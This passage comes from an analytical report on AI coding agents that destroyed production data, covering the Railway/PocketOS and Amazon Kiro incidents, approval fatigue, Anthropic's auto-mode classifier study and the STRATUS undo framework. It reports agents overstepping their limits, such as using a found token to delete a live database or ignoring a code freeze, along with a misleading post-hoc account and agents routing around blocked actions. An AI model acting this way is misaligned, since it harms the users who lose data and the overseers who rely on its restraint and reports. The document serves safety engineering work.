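Cloudflare has also written a mandatory set of engineering rules, the Codex, and uses AI code reviews to flag possible violations, which a person must then review. One rule requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state before processing anything. A reviewer applying that rule might have questioned a clean-up job that accepted a list of every customer's prefixes. But the February code had already passed one review, by people concentrating on a different part of the process. Even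 a better review has to recognise the fault in advance, whereas a deletion quota can stop the job after reviewers have missed the fault.

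## Railway 2026: an AI agent, one deletion call and a delay that covered only the dashboard

A limit on the number of deletions gives no protection when all the data is in one object. According to the AI Incident Database, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its database was on a single volume, or virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway, and the agent deleted the volume with one request.

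### What each side says

PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, on X within two days. He wrote that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a login credential that didn't match. It decided by itself to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume. It used an access token (a secret string that identifies an authorised account to the API) that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.

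The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at the rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway and Crane agree that an agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, that the API carried out the deletion immediately with no way to undo it, and that the token gave access to everything in the account. Only Crane reports the staging task, the mismatched credential, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds. Abdelwahab repeats Crane's claim that nobody had asked for a deletion, but Railway could see only the request it received, not what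 had happened in Crane's editor.

They disagree about the tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. But in August 2025, Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens that work in only one environment of one project. Crane has a stronger case when he complains that nobody could limit a token to certain operations, and that Railway gave no warning of how much his token could do. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

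Crane also believed that the backups were gone, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case a data centre fails. For more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got all of it back but doesn't say which copy it came from.

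### Two routes to the same deletion

When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company kept the data for 48 hours and emailed a link for restoring it. Deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. *Volume limit applied on <10 volumes*, an older support thread by ddsna, shows that the dashboard delay existed well before the incident.

Railway had documented the difference in *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, which warns, in a copy from 14 April 2026, that the request permanently deletes the volume and all its data. The day before, a customer had lost production data this way. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer deleted one through the API, and it was the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour delay applied only to the dashboard and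 that the API "bypasses this safeguard", and offered no recovery.

That was 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, so Railway knew that a customer could lose a production database this way. The behaviour matched the documentation, which is probably why the company treated the case as user error. But a customer who hadn't read the documentation and had once undone a deletion in the dashboard could reasonably expect the API to work the same way.

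As with Azure's delete lock, the protection depended on the interface. Railway delayed deletions made in the dashboard but not those made through the API, which is what scripts and agents used, and they can do the most damage before anyone looks. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always run whatever an authenticated caller asked for, and that automated deployment scripts relied on this.

Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. An employee confirmed the change in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread started by sungkhum, and the company announced it in *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May. Railway also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups. But in November 2026 its *Backups* page still listed as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer who wants a copy that survives a wipe has to keep it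 somewhere else.

### Why counting deletions would not have helped

A rate limit on destructive operations, which Crane complains Railway's API lacked, would have made no difference. PocketOS had one production volume, so N = 1 in the formula L ≤ min(N − F, b + r·t). A token bucket holding even one token would have allowed the agent to delete that volume immediately, as would a quota of one deletion a year. Microsoft's default threshold of 500 deletions is far too high to catch a single deletion. Only a quota of zero, which is a ban on deletion, would have stopped the agent.

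Limiting the gigabytes that an account may delete in a day would help only a little more than limiting the number of volumes, because a small company's live database can easily be smaller than a test dataset that nobody needs. A better sign of a volume's importance is whether a running program is using it, which Crane suggests the API should have pointed out. Software could refuse to delete a volume in use. An agent could still detach the volume first, but that would take a second deliberate step.

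### What could have stopped or reversed it

The table compares five protections in the PocketOS case and in the customer's mistake of 13 April. It assumes that PocketOS had only one production volume and that each protection worked as intended.

| Protection | PocketOS, 24 April | Wrong volume, 13 April |
|---|---|---|
| Quota of one or more deletions | Data lost | Data lost |
| 48-hour delay | Owner can restore the data | Owner can restore the data |
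| Token for the staging environment only | Request refused | Data lost, because the customer was working on production |
| Floor of one production volume | Request refused | Data lost, because another volume remained |
| Deletion protection on the volume | Request refused until someone lifts the protection | Request refused until someone lifts the protection |

The simplest fix for PocketOS is a floor of one production database, which would allow no deletions, since N − F = 1 − 1 = 0. But the software has to identify which volumes count toward the floor. On 13 April there were two, so a floor of one would have let the customer delete either. An agent could also satisfy the floor by creating an empty database before deleting the full one.

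A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Crane's token was for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, he would have needed a token for the production environment. Railway's project tokens restrict where a command may act but not what it may do, so a command using that token might also have deleted the volume. In August 2026 a customer asked for a read-only token to give an agent, and the accepted answer in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* was that Railway had none.

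Railway prefers agents to use its MCP server, which offers them a fixed set of tools. The company launched the server in *Changelog #0286* (2026), a week before the incident. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and no token stays on the disk. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The PocketOS agent found a token in a file and called the API directly, and an agent connected to the MCP server could do the same on any machine with such a file.

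Old tokens are therefore worth finding and revoking. Since November 2026, administrators have been able to see and revoke every token for their workspace, including those that colleagues created, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026). Previously, only a token's creator could do this. But the PocketOS token covered a whole account, and the announcement doesn't mention tokens of that broader type.

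Deletion protection is a setting on a single volume that someone must switch off before the volume can be deleted. It would have covered both cases, but like an Azure lock, it stops an agent only if the agent lacks permission to remove it. Crane proposes requiring users to type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent can look up a name and type it, so only the message to a person adds much protection.

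The delay is the only protection in the table that doesn't require anyone to have classified the volume or the token correctly beforehand, but someone has to notice the deletion before the delay ends. Crane noticed within minutes. If a company lost a volume on a Friday afternoon and didn't look until Monday, the 48 hours would have run out on Sunday. Google's usual delays of 15 to 60 days leave much more time.

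The owner also has to know how to restore the data. In July 2026 a customer accidentally deleted a development database and tried to recover it by attaching the volume to another service. The command reported success, but the volume stayed frozen and the data was lost. Railway's support bot explains in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) that the customer should have used the link in the email.

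The delay also does not cover data that someone deletes from inside the database. An agent with the database's password can empty every table without deleting the volume, and then only a backup can restore the data.

### The costs of a 48-hour delay

Someone has to pay for the storage while a deletion is pending. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reports a bill of about two cents a month for a 116-megabyte volume awaiting deletion. At that price, keeping a full terabyte for two more days would cost around $10, which is little compared with losing a database. Akamai's *Delete a volume* describes the opposite choice, in which deletion ends billing immediately and is permanent.

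The delay can also block other work. A customer on Railway's free plan deleted a service and couldn't install a new copy, because the old volume still counted toward the plan's storage limit. The answer in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* was to wait. A provider could avoid this by not counting deleted volumes toward the limit, though customers might then use deletion as free temporary storage.

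Data that a company must erase by law is a harder problem. A two-day delay probably satisfies a rule such as the European Union's, which requires erasure "without undue delay", but it wouldn't satisfy a court order or contract that requires immediate destruction. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) asked Railway to force-delete a volume, and the support bot answered that nobody, including staff, could shorten the 48 hours. This helps protect against an agent with a stolen or forgotten token, because there is no override for it to find. But a customer who must erase data urgently would have to overwrite it inside the database first, and Railway's off-site copies might still hold it.

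Unclear messages make the delay confusing. Railway's API returned a plain success for meirelon's deletion request, but the volume stayed on the list. The customer concluded that the deletion had failed and tried four more ways, including attaching the volume to new services and deleting those. An agent might also keep trying, and could damage something that has no delay. meirelon suggested that the message say the volume is queued for deletion and will remain for 48 hours, a change that would take Railway almost no work.

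### Prohibitions in words

The agent's instructions included rules against this sort of action. Afterwards, it quoted one that begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and makes an exception when the user explicitly requests them. Crane says the rules it cited match Cursor's standard instructions and his own project's rules.

Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally apply. Most engineers would infer from a ban on erasing code history that they shouldn't erase a database either, but a written rule works only if the agent recognises, before it acts, that the action is destructive and that the rule covers it. If the agent took the volume for a disposable test copy, even a better rule might not have stopped it. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits belong in the API and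 the token system.

Landes, in *‘I Violated Every Principle’*, compares the deletion to an earlier one by the agent of Replit, which builds and runs programs for its users. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his production database. His instruction was clear, whereas the git rule was arguably ambiguous. But the freeze existed only in the conversation, and the agent could still write to the database. Replit later began separating development databases from production ones automatically, so that an agent working on a program would not be connected to the live data.

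Limits in software can also fail. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which an agent deleted files in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to let agents read but not change anything. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. Engineers can reproduce such a bug and fix it for every user, whereas firmer instructions may not change what a model does next time.

These cases don't show how often agents break written instructions, because nobody reports the times an agent obeyed. Such instructions may well prevent many mistakes. The accepted answer to the customer who wanted a read-only token recommended instructing the agent to ask before any destructive action. That is sensible as an additional safeguard, but the same kind of protection had just failed at PocketOS.

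### The "confession"

Crane later asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record", and many headlines called it a confession.

It is better to treat the agent's apology as more generated text. A language model writes an answer that fits the conversation so far, which by then contained the rules, the deletion and an upset user asking for an explanation. An apology that lists the broken rules fits that conversation well, regardless of what produced the deletion command. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* makes a similar point when it calls the models behind such agents obsequious. Futurism warns that Crane's account isn't wholly reliable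 because it relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

Parts of the text can be checked against a log of the session, which would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request, but no log can confirm that it "guessed" the volume belonged to staging. The Replit agent's statements after it deleted data were unreliable even on plain facts. It told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, and he found that he could.

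### Do agents lack a sense of what a deletion will affect?

Abdelwahab argues that an agent has "no real sense of blast radius", meaning how much an action will damage. He writes that a person knows production and staging are different even when the API treats them the same. Railway's changelog adds that a human hesitates before a bad command, whereas an agent calls the next tool.

Antipov (2026) describes a similar case in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report. In July 2026, the newer model Claude Opus 5 treated a production database as a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. According to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, a developer lost two and a half years of records earlier in 2026 in another incident, which was blamed on Claude.

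But people make the same mistake. The customer of 13 April reported personally deleting the wrong volume through the same API, and hesitation didn't prevent the mistake. The Amazon employee who took down S3 in 2017 and the Google engineer who sent a whole network's machines for disk erasure also didn't foresee the effects of their commands. A few publicized agent failures aren't enough to show that agents judge consequences worse than people do. Testing this would require giving engineers and agents the same tasks and information and counting their errors.

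The information matters because Railway's API revealed little about what a deletion would affect. The request identifies a volume by a string of letters and digits, which doesn't show whether the data is live. Railway's documentation also distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", the volume as it exists in one environment, and the deletion request names the volume. If PocketOS's volume had an instance in both staging and production, deleting it for the sake of staging could have removed both. Neither side has confirmed that this happened, but an engineer with only that string could have made the same error. Railway also has an interest in the argument, since blaming agents draws attention away from a gap in its own API.

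The agent's behavior before the deletion is more distinctive. According to Crane, it lacked the access it needed, searched unrelated files for a token and used one that nobody had given it for the task. Many engineers would have stopped and asked instead. The agent failed to respect the limits of its task, which an agent could do even if it knew exactly what the volume held.

Abdelwahab's observation that agents work faster and take more steps than people is easier to defend, and it is enough to justify the delay. Suppose people and agents are equally careful, and one command in 100,000 destroys something important by mistake. An engineer who issues 50 commands a day makes such a mistake about once in 2,000 working days. A company whose agents issue 5,000 commands a day should expect one every 20 days.

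## Asking for judgment: Amazon's peer review and Anthropic's test of approval prompts

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a delay that applies no matter who sends the request. Four months before the deletion, Amazon had an outage involving an AI agent, and the main remedy it named was review by a second person.

### The interruption of AWS Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, stopped working in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives the date as 15 December but marks it as approximate.

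The claim that an agent caused the outage comes from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. AWS would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineer hadn't needed it.

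Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). The company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and it told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a "coincidence". It called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and said no customer had contacted it about the problem.

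The accounts also differ on whether there was another such outage. Employees told the Financial Times about an earlier one involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool. Amazon first replied that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". A day after the article appeared, Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

Both accounts of the December outage could be true, since the misconfigured role made the deletion possible and the agent may have chosen to carry it out. Amazon didn't address in its statements whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. An engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand, but wouldn't necessarily have done so. To support the word "coincidence", Amazon would have to compare how often changes go wrong with and without AI tools. It said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with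 them, but gave no figures. Neither account is easy to check, because Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources are anonymous.

According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and users configure what it may do. Amazon hasn't said whether the engineer approved the deletion or had set Kiro to act without asking. If the engineer approved it, an approval prompt had failed to prevent the deletion before Amazon added another human check.

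### Peer review as the remedy

Amazon said it had added numerous safeguards after the outage, but it named only staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". After the 2017 S3 outage, by contrast, it had described limits in the tool itself. The unnamed safeguards may include similar limits, so Amazon wasn't necessarily relying on judgment alone.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding these measures only afterwards fits poorly with blaming the user. This argument is only partly convincing, because a second reviewer is also a sensible safeguard against human error.

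Peer review for "production access" could mean that a colleague approves each change, or only an engineer's request for access. If it covers only the request, an agent using that access could still delete an environment without anyone looking at the command. A colleague who saw the command beforehand could have asked what customers would use while Kiro rebuilt the environment.

A minimum-capacity floor could have dealt with the same problem. If the software required at least one working environment at all times, Kiro would have had to build the new one before deleting the old. The company would have to pay for two environments for a while, and some systems can't easily run two copies at once. A replacement that appeared healthy but lacked some settings would also satisfy the floor, while a careful reviewer might notice the missing settings.

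Agents can produce changes faster than people can review them. Suppose a team's agents make 100 production changes a day and each takes five minutes to review properly. The reviews would take eight hours and 20 minutes a day, so the team would have to employ a full-time reviewer, make fewer changes or review them less carefully.

Reviewers may also not realise that they are missing things. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, failed visibly on others, and on the rest contained a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. The participants were checking code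 rather than commands, so the result may not carry over fully to peer review. But people who review a production change beforehand also have no visible failure to alert them.

Amazon's retail business faced a similar choice in March 2026. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) describes four serious incidents on its shopping site in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. An internal note announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the measures cover about 335 systems for 90 days. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times, adds that less senior engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

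Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved such a tool, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. It also concedes that its systems let the engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have. A senior reviewer might have caught the bad advice, but the concession suggests that Amazon's systems need limits on how far any error can spread, such as a staged rollout.

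### Why people stop reading approval prompts

Peer review relies on a colleague's judgment, whereas an approval prompt usually goes to the person already working with the agent, who may see hundreds of them a day. People tend to pay less attention as the prompts accumulate, which researchers call approval fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. The way users reviewed actions contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to a mode that approves everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Because the collection includes only cases that ended in harm, it can't show how often prompts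 prevented harm.

Reading an approval prompt more carefully won't help if it lacks the information needed to make a decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. Technical users can often judge such a command, but others typically can't.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. It recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, so that people can focus on the ones that can't.

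Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to ask whether more prompts could make a system less safe. The model assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C requests and then becomes less reliable. After n requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th request and only a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions, many chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer had to approve all of them, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through. When a separate program first scored the risk and sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64 percent, the figure fell to 42 percent, even though the program let some dangerous actions run without review.

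Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of people. The assumption about fresh reviewers is also generous, because people in Anthropic's experiment, described below, missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

### How Anthropic's classifier judges a command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally prompted users to approve commands and file changes. Its newer auto mode replaces most of those prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and small-team plans in August 2026.

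Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains how the classifier works. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no check. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go through a quick yes-or-no test tuned to block uncertain cases. If the test flags an action, the model reconsiders it, reasoning step by step before deciding.

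The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for a dangerous action. It also removes the output of earlier commands, which could contain hostile instructions. Without that output, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up or made up the name of the job it is trying to delete.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The quick test alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4 percent. If an agent takes 500 harmless actions a day, the full process would wrongly block about two of them. A wrong block usually does little harm because the agent tries another way.

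The second look also lets more of the dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where an agent exceeded what the user had authorised, the quick test missed 6.6 percent and the full process missed 17 percent, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. An engineer reviewing a colleague's work could misread a vague instruction in the same way. A deletion quota avoids this error because it doesn't depend on what the user meant.

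### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, compares the classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

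The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
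| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

About 10 percent of the commands (110) got past both the tester and the classifier. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The testers added very little as a second layer of protection. They blocked 15 percent of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. Perhaps some commands look harmless to both people and models.

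People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but the group that reached 50 prompts may also have included more testers who approve without reading, since they get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the timing of the dangerous prompt.

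Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter sessions or more breaks therefore wouldn't prevent most of the misses.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes.

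The testers weren't guarding their own systems, so they had less reason to read a prompt than someone who could lose a company's database. Knowing about the evaluation might have made them more careful, but they probably thought it was about their coding. Even if engineers protecting their own systems caught the commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch about 41 percent, less than half the classifier's rate.

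Anthropic also doesn't list the commands the vendor used or say how many different ones there were. If they closely matched the kinds of action that the classifier's written rules prohibit, the test would favour the classifier.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked during the experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent makes overblocking an unlikely explanation, but it comes from an earlier test on different data.

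Outsiders can test the classifier themselves. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) released a stress test of auto mode in April, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. To repeat the comparison with people, outsiders would need the same commands and a similar group of testers.

Unlike the testers in the experiment, a peer reviewer hasn't spent the day clicking through prompts and may feel responsible to a colleague. If two people were as inattentive as the average tester and made their mistakes independently, at least one would catch a dangerous command about 25 percent of the time (1 − 0.864²). A good peer reviewer should do better than that, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

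### What users do with real prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't by itself show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, so they evidently do read some requests. Plans appear less often than command prompts and include more explanation, which may be why they get more attention. However, many users probably rejected a plan because they wanted the work done differently, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how many dangers they caught.

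Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Without the classifier, those sessions would realistically have no check at all.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily mean less supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users both turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. This works for mistakes that develop over several minutes, but it would have been too slow to stop the PocketOS deletion, which took a single request.

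Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

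These percentages don't measure how likely harm is in an ordinary session, because they are shares of the sessions that the monitoring flagged. Suppose it flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, and ten in each group contained serious harm. The shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The difference is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the controlled experiment is much better evidence.

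### Where the classifier resembles a limit

The experiment compared people's judgment with a model's. It had no group in which software enforced a deletion quota or a minimum-capacity floor, so it can't show whether either would have done better than the classifier.

In one of Anthropic's internal examples, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods during a long session and queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't say what the user had asked for or whether another safeguard would have stopped the commands.

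A quota could have limited the damage from this mistake without requiring any judgment. If the software had let an agent affect no more than 50 pods before a person checked, the other 1,950 would have been safe even if the classifier had approved the command. A Kubernetes disruption budget wouldn't have been enough, because it doesn't apply to killing processes inside a pod.

The classifier can catch mistakes that a quota would miss, such as the deletion of one important volume. Anthropic designed it to block an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for other access tokens. Crane says the PocketOS incident began this way, but that agent ran in Cursor, so the incident didn't test the classifier.

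Auto mode also has fixed refusals, which Anthropic calls hard denies. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add their own hard denies, such as a ban on deleting production databases.

A hard deny is closer to an encoded limit because the user's consent doesn't override it. But a model still has to recognise that an action falls under the rule, whereas a lock on the database applies whether or not the model recognises this.

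Auto mode has one simple encoded limit. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops relying on the classifier and goes back to manual approval. This circuit breaker only requires the software to count. It matters because an agent whose command is blocked will often look for another way to do the same thing. Its weakness is that a person has to take over late in a session, when the testers did worst. According to Anthropic, sessions without a user interface end instead, which is safer but leaves the task unfinished.

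### Judging effects instead of commands

People and classifiers can both approve a harmful command because its text looks harmless. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed in a test with a different model as the classifier. In each case, the user had asked for exactly that command. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables.

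The paper's proposed system first runs a command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed that the file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update. A typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

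A similar report could help a human reviewer, who might miss what a long command does but would probably notice a report that it deletes three tables. The method depends on how closely the sandbox resembles the real system. Cloudflare's faulty clean-up job passed its tests partly because the test data didn't reveal the problem, and a report from a sandbox with the same data wouldn't have revealed it either.

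Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He would rather find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That would also protect against mistakes that both the agent and its reviewer miss, though an agent that manages servers needs some dangerous access.

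### Reviewing production changes oneself

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it warned in its March post that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. This advice is reasonable even though people in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The testers were handling a stream of mostly routine prompts, whereas someone who reviews two production changes a day has time to check what each one affects. However, Anthropic's data doesn't show how well careful reviewers do.

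The user also has to know when a production change is coming, and Crane had no particular reason to watch an agent working in staging. With the confirmation message he later proposed, he would have received a single request when his judgment was needed.

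## Tests of limits enforced outside the AI agent

In Anthropic's experiment, people and a language model each approved some dangerous commands. Several research groups have instead tried having an AI agent propose an action and conventional software decide whether the action may run, or whether its effects may stay.

### STRATUS: undoing repairs that make things worse

STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a group of agents that repair faulty cloud systems without human help. One agent detects faults, one diagnoses them, one attempts repairs and one undoes failed repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read the system's state, and a lock ensures that only one agent changes the system at a time.

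A severity score measures how badly the system is doing:

μ = w₁·A + w₂·V + w₃·L

Here A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service agreements, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are weights. A complete crash counts as infinite severity. Each repair follows the same steps:

1. The repair agent records the state of the system.
2. It runs at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay.
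4. If the score is higher, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last one.

In one example, a repair with a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the repair returns it to 15. Since no completed attempt leaves the score higher, a series of attempts can't leave the system worse than it started.

That guarantee depends on every undo working. STRATUS therefore refuses commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that their filter may miss some destructive commands and that changes reaching outside the system are hard to undo perfectly. *Atomix*, by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, addresses that second problem by holding back an action's effects, where possible, until it is safe to commit them.

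The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In another example, the agent shuts down every copy of a program, changes its settings and starts three new copies. Severity rises from 15 to 22 before it falls to 11, and customers have no service in between. A minimum-capacity floor would prevent that interruption but also block this successful repair.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on simulated faults from two benchmarks. The table gives the results for the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, where every agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

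| Agent | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab's own agent | 6 | 223 seconds | $0.21 |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| STRATUS, repeated attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| STRATUS, repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Undo tripled the number of problems solved, because each new attempt started from the original fault instead of the damage left by the last one. STRATUS took more than three times as long as AIOpsLab's agent, which could matter during an outage. These figures count repairs, so they don't show how often the rule kept an agent from making an outage worse.

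On the other benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, compared with 9 percent for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight of the problems, it benefited from an artificial fault that disappeared when the affected program restarted. Both benchmarks also have lenient tests for success. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), a repair passes in AIOpsLab if every service is running afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert clears.

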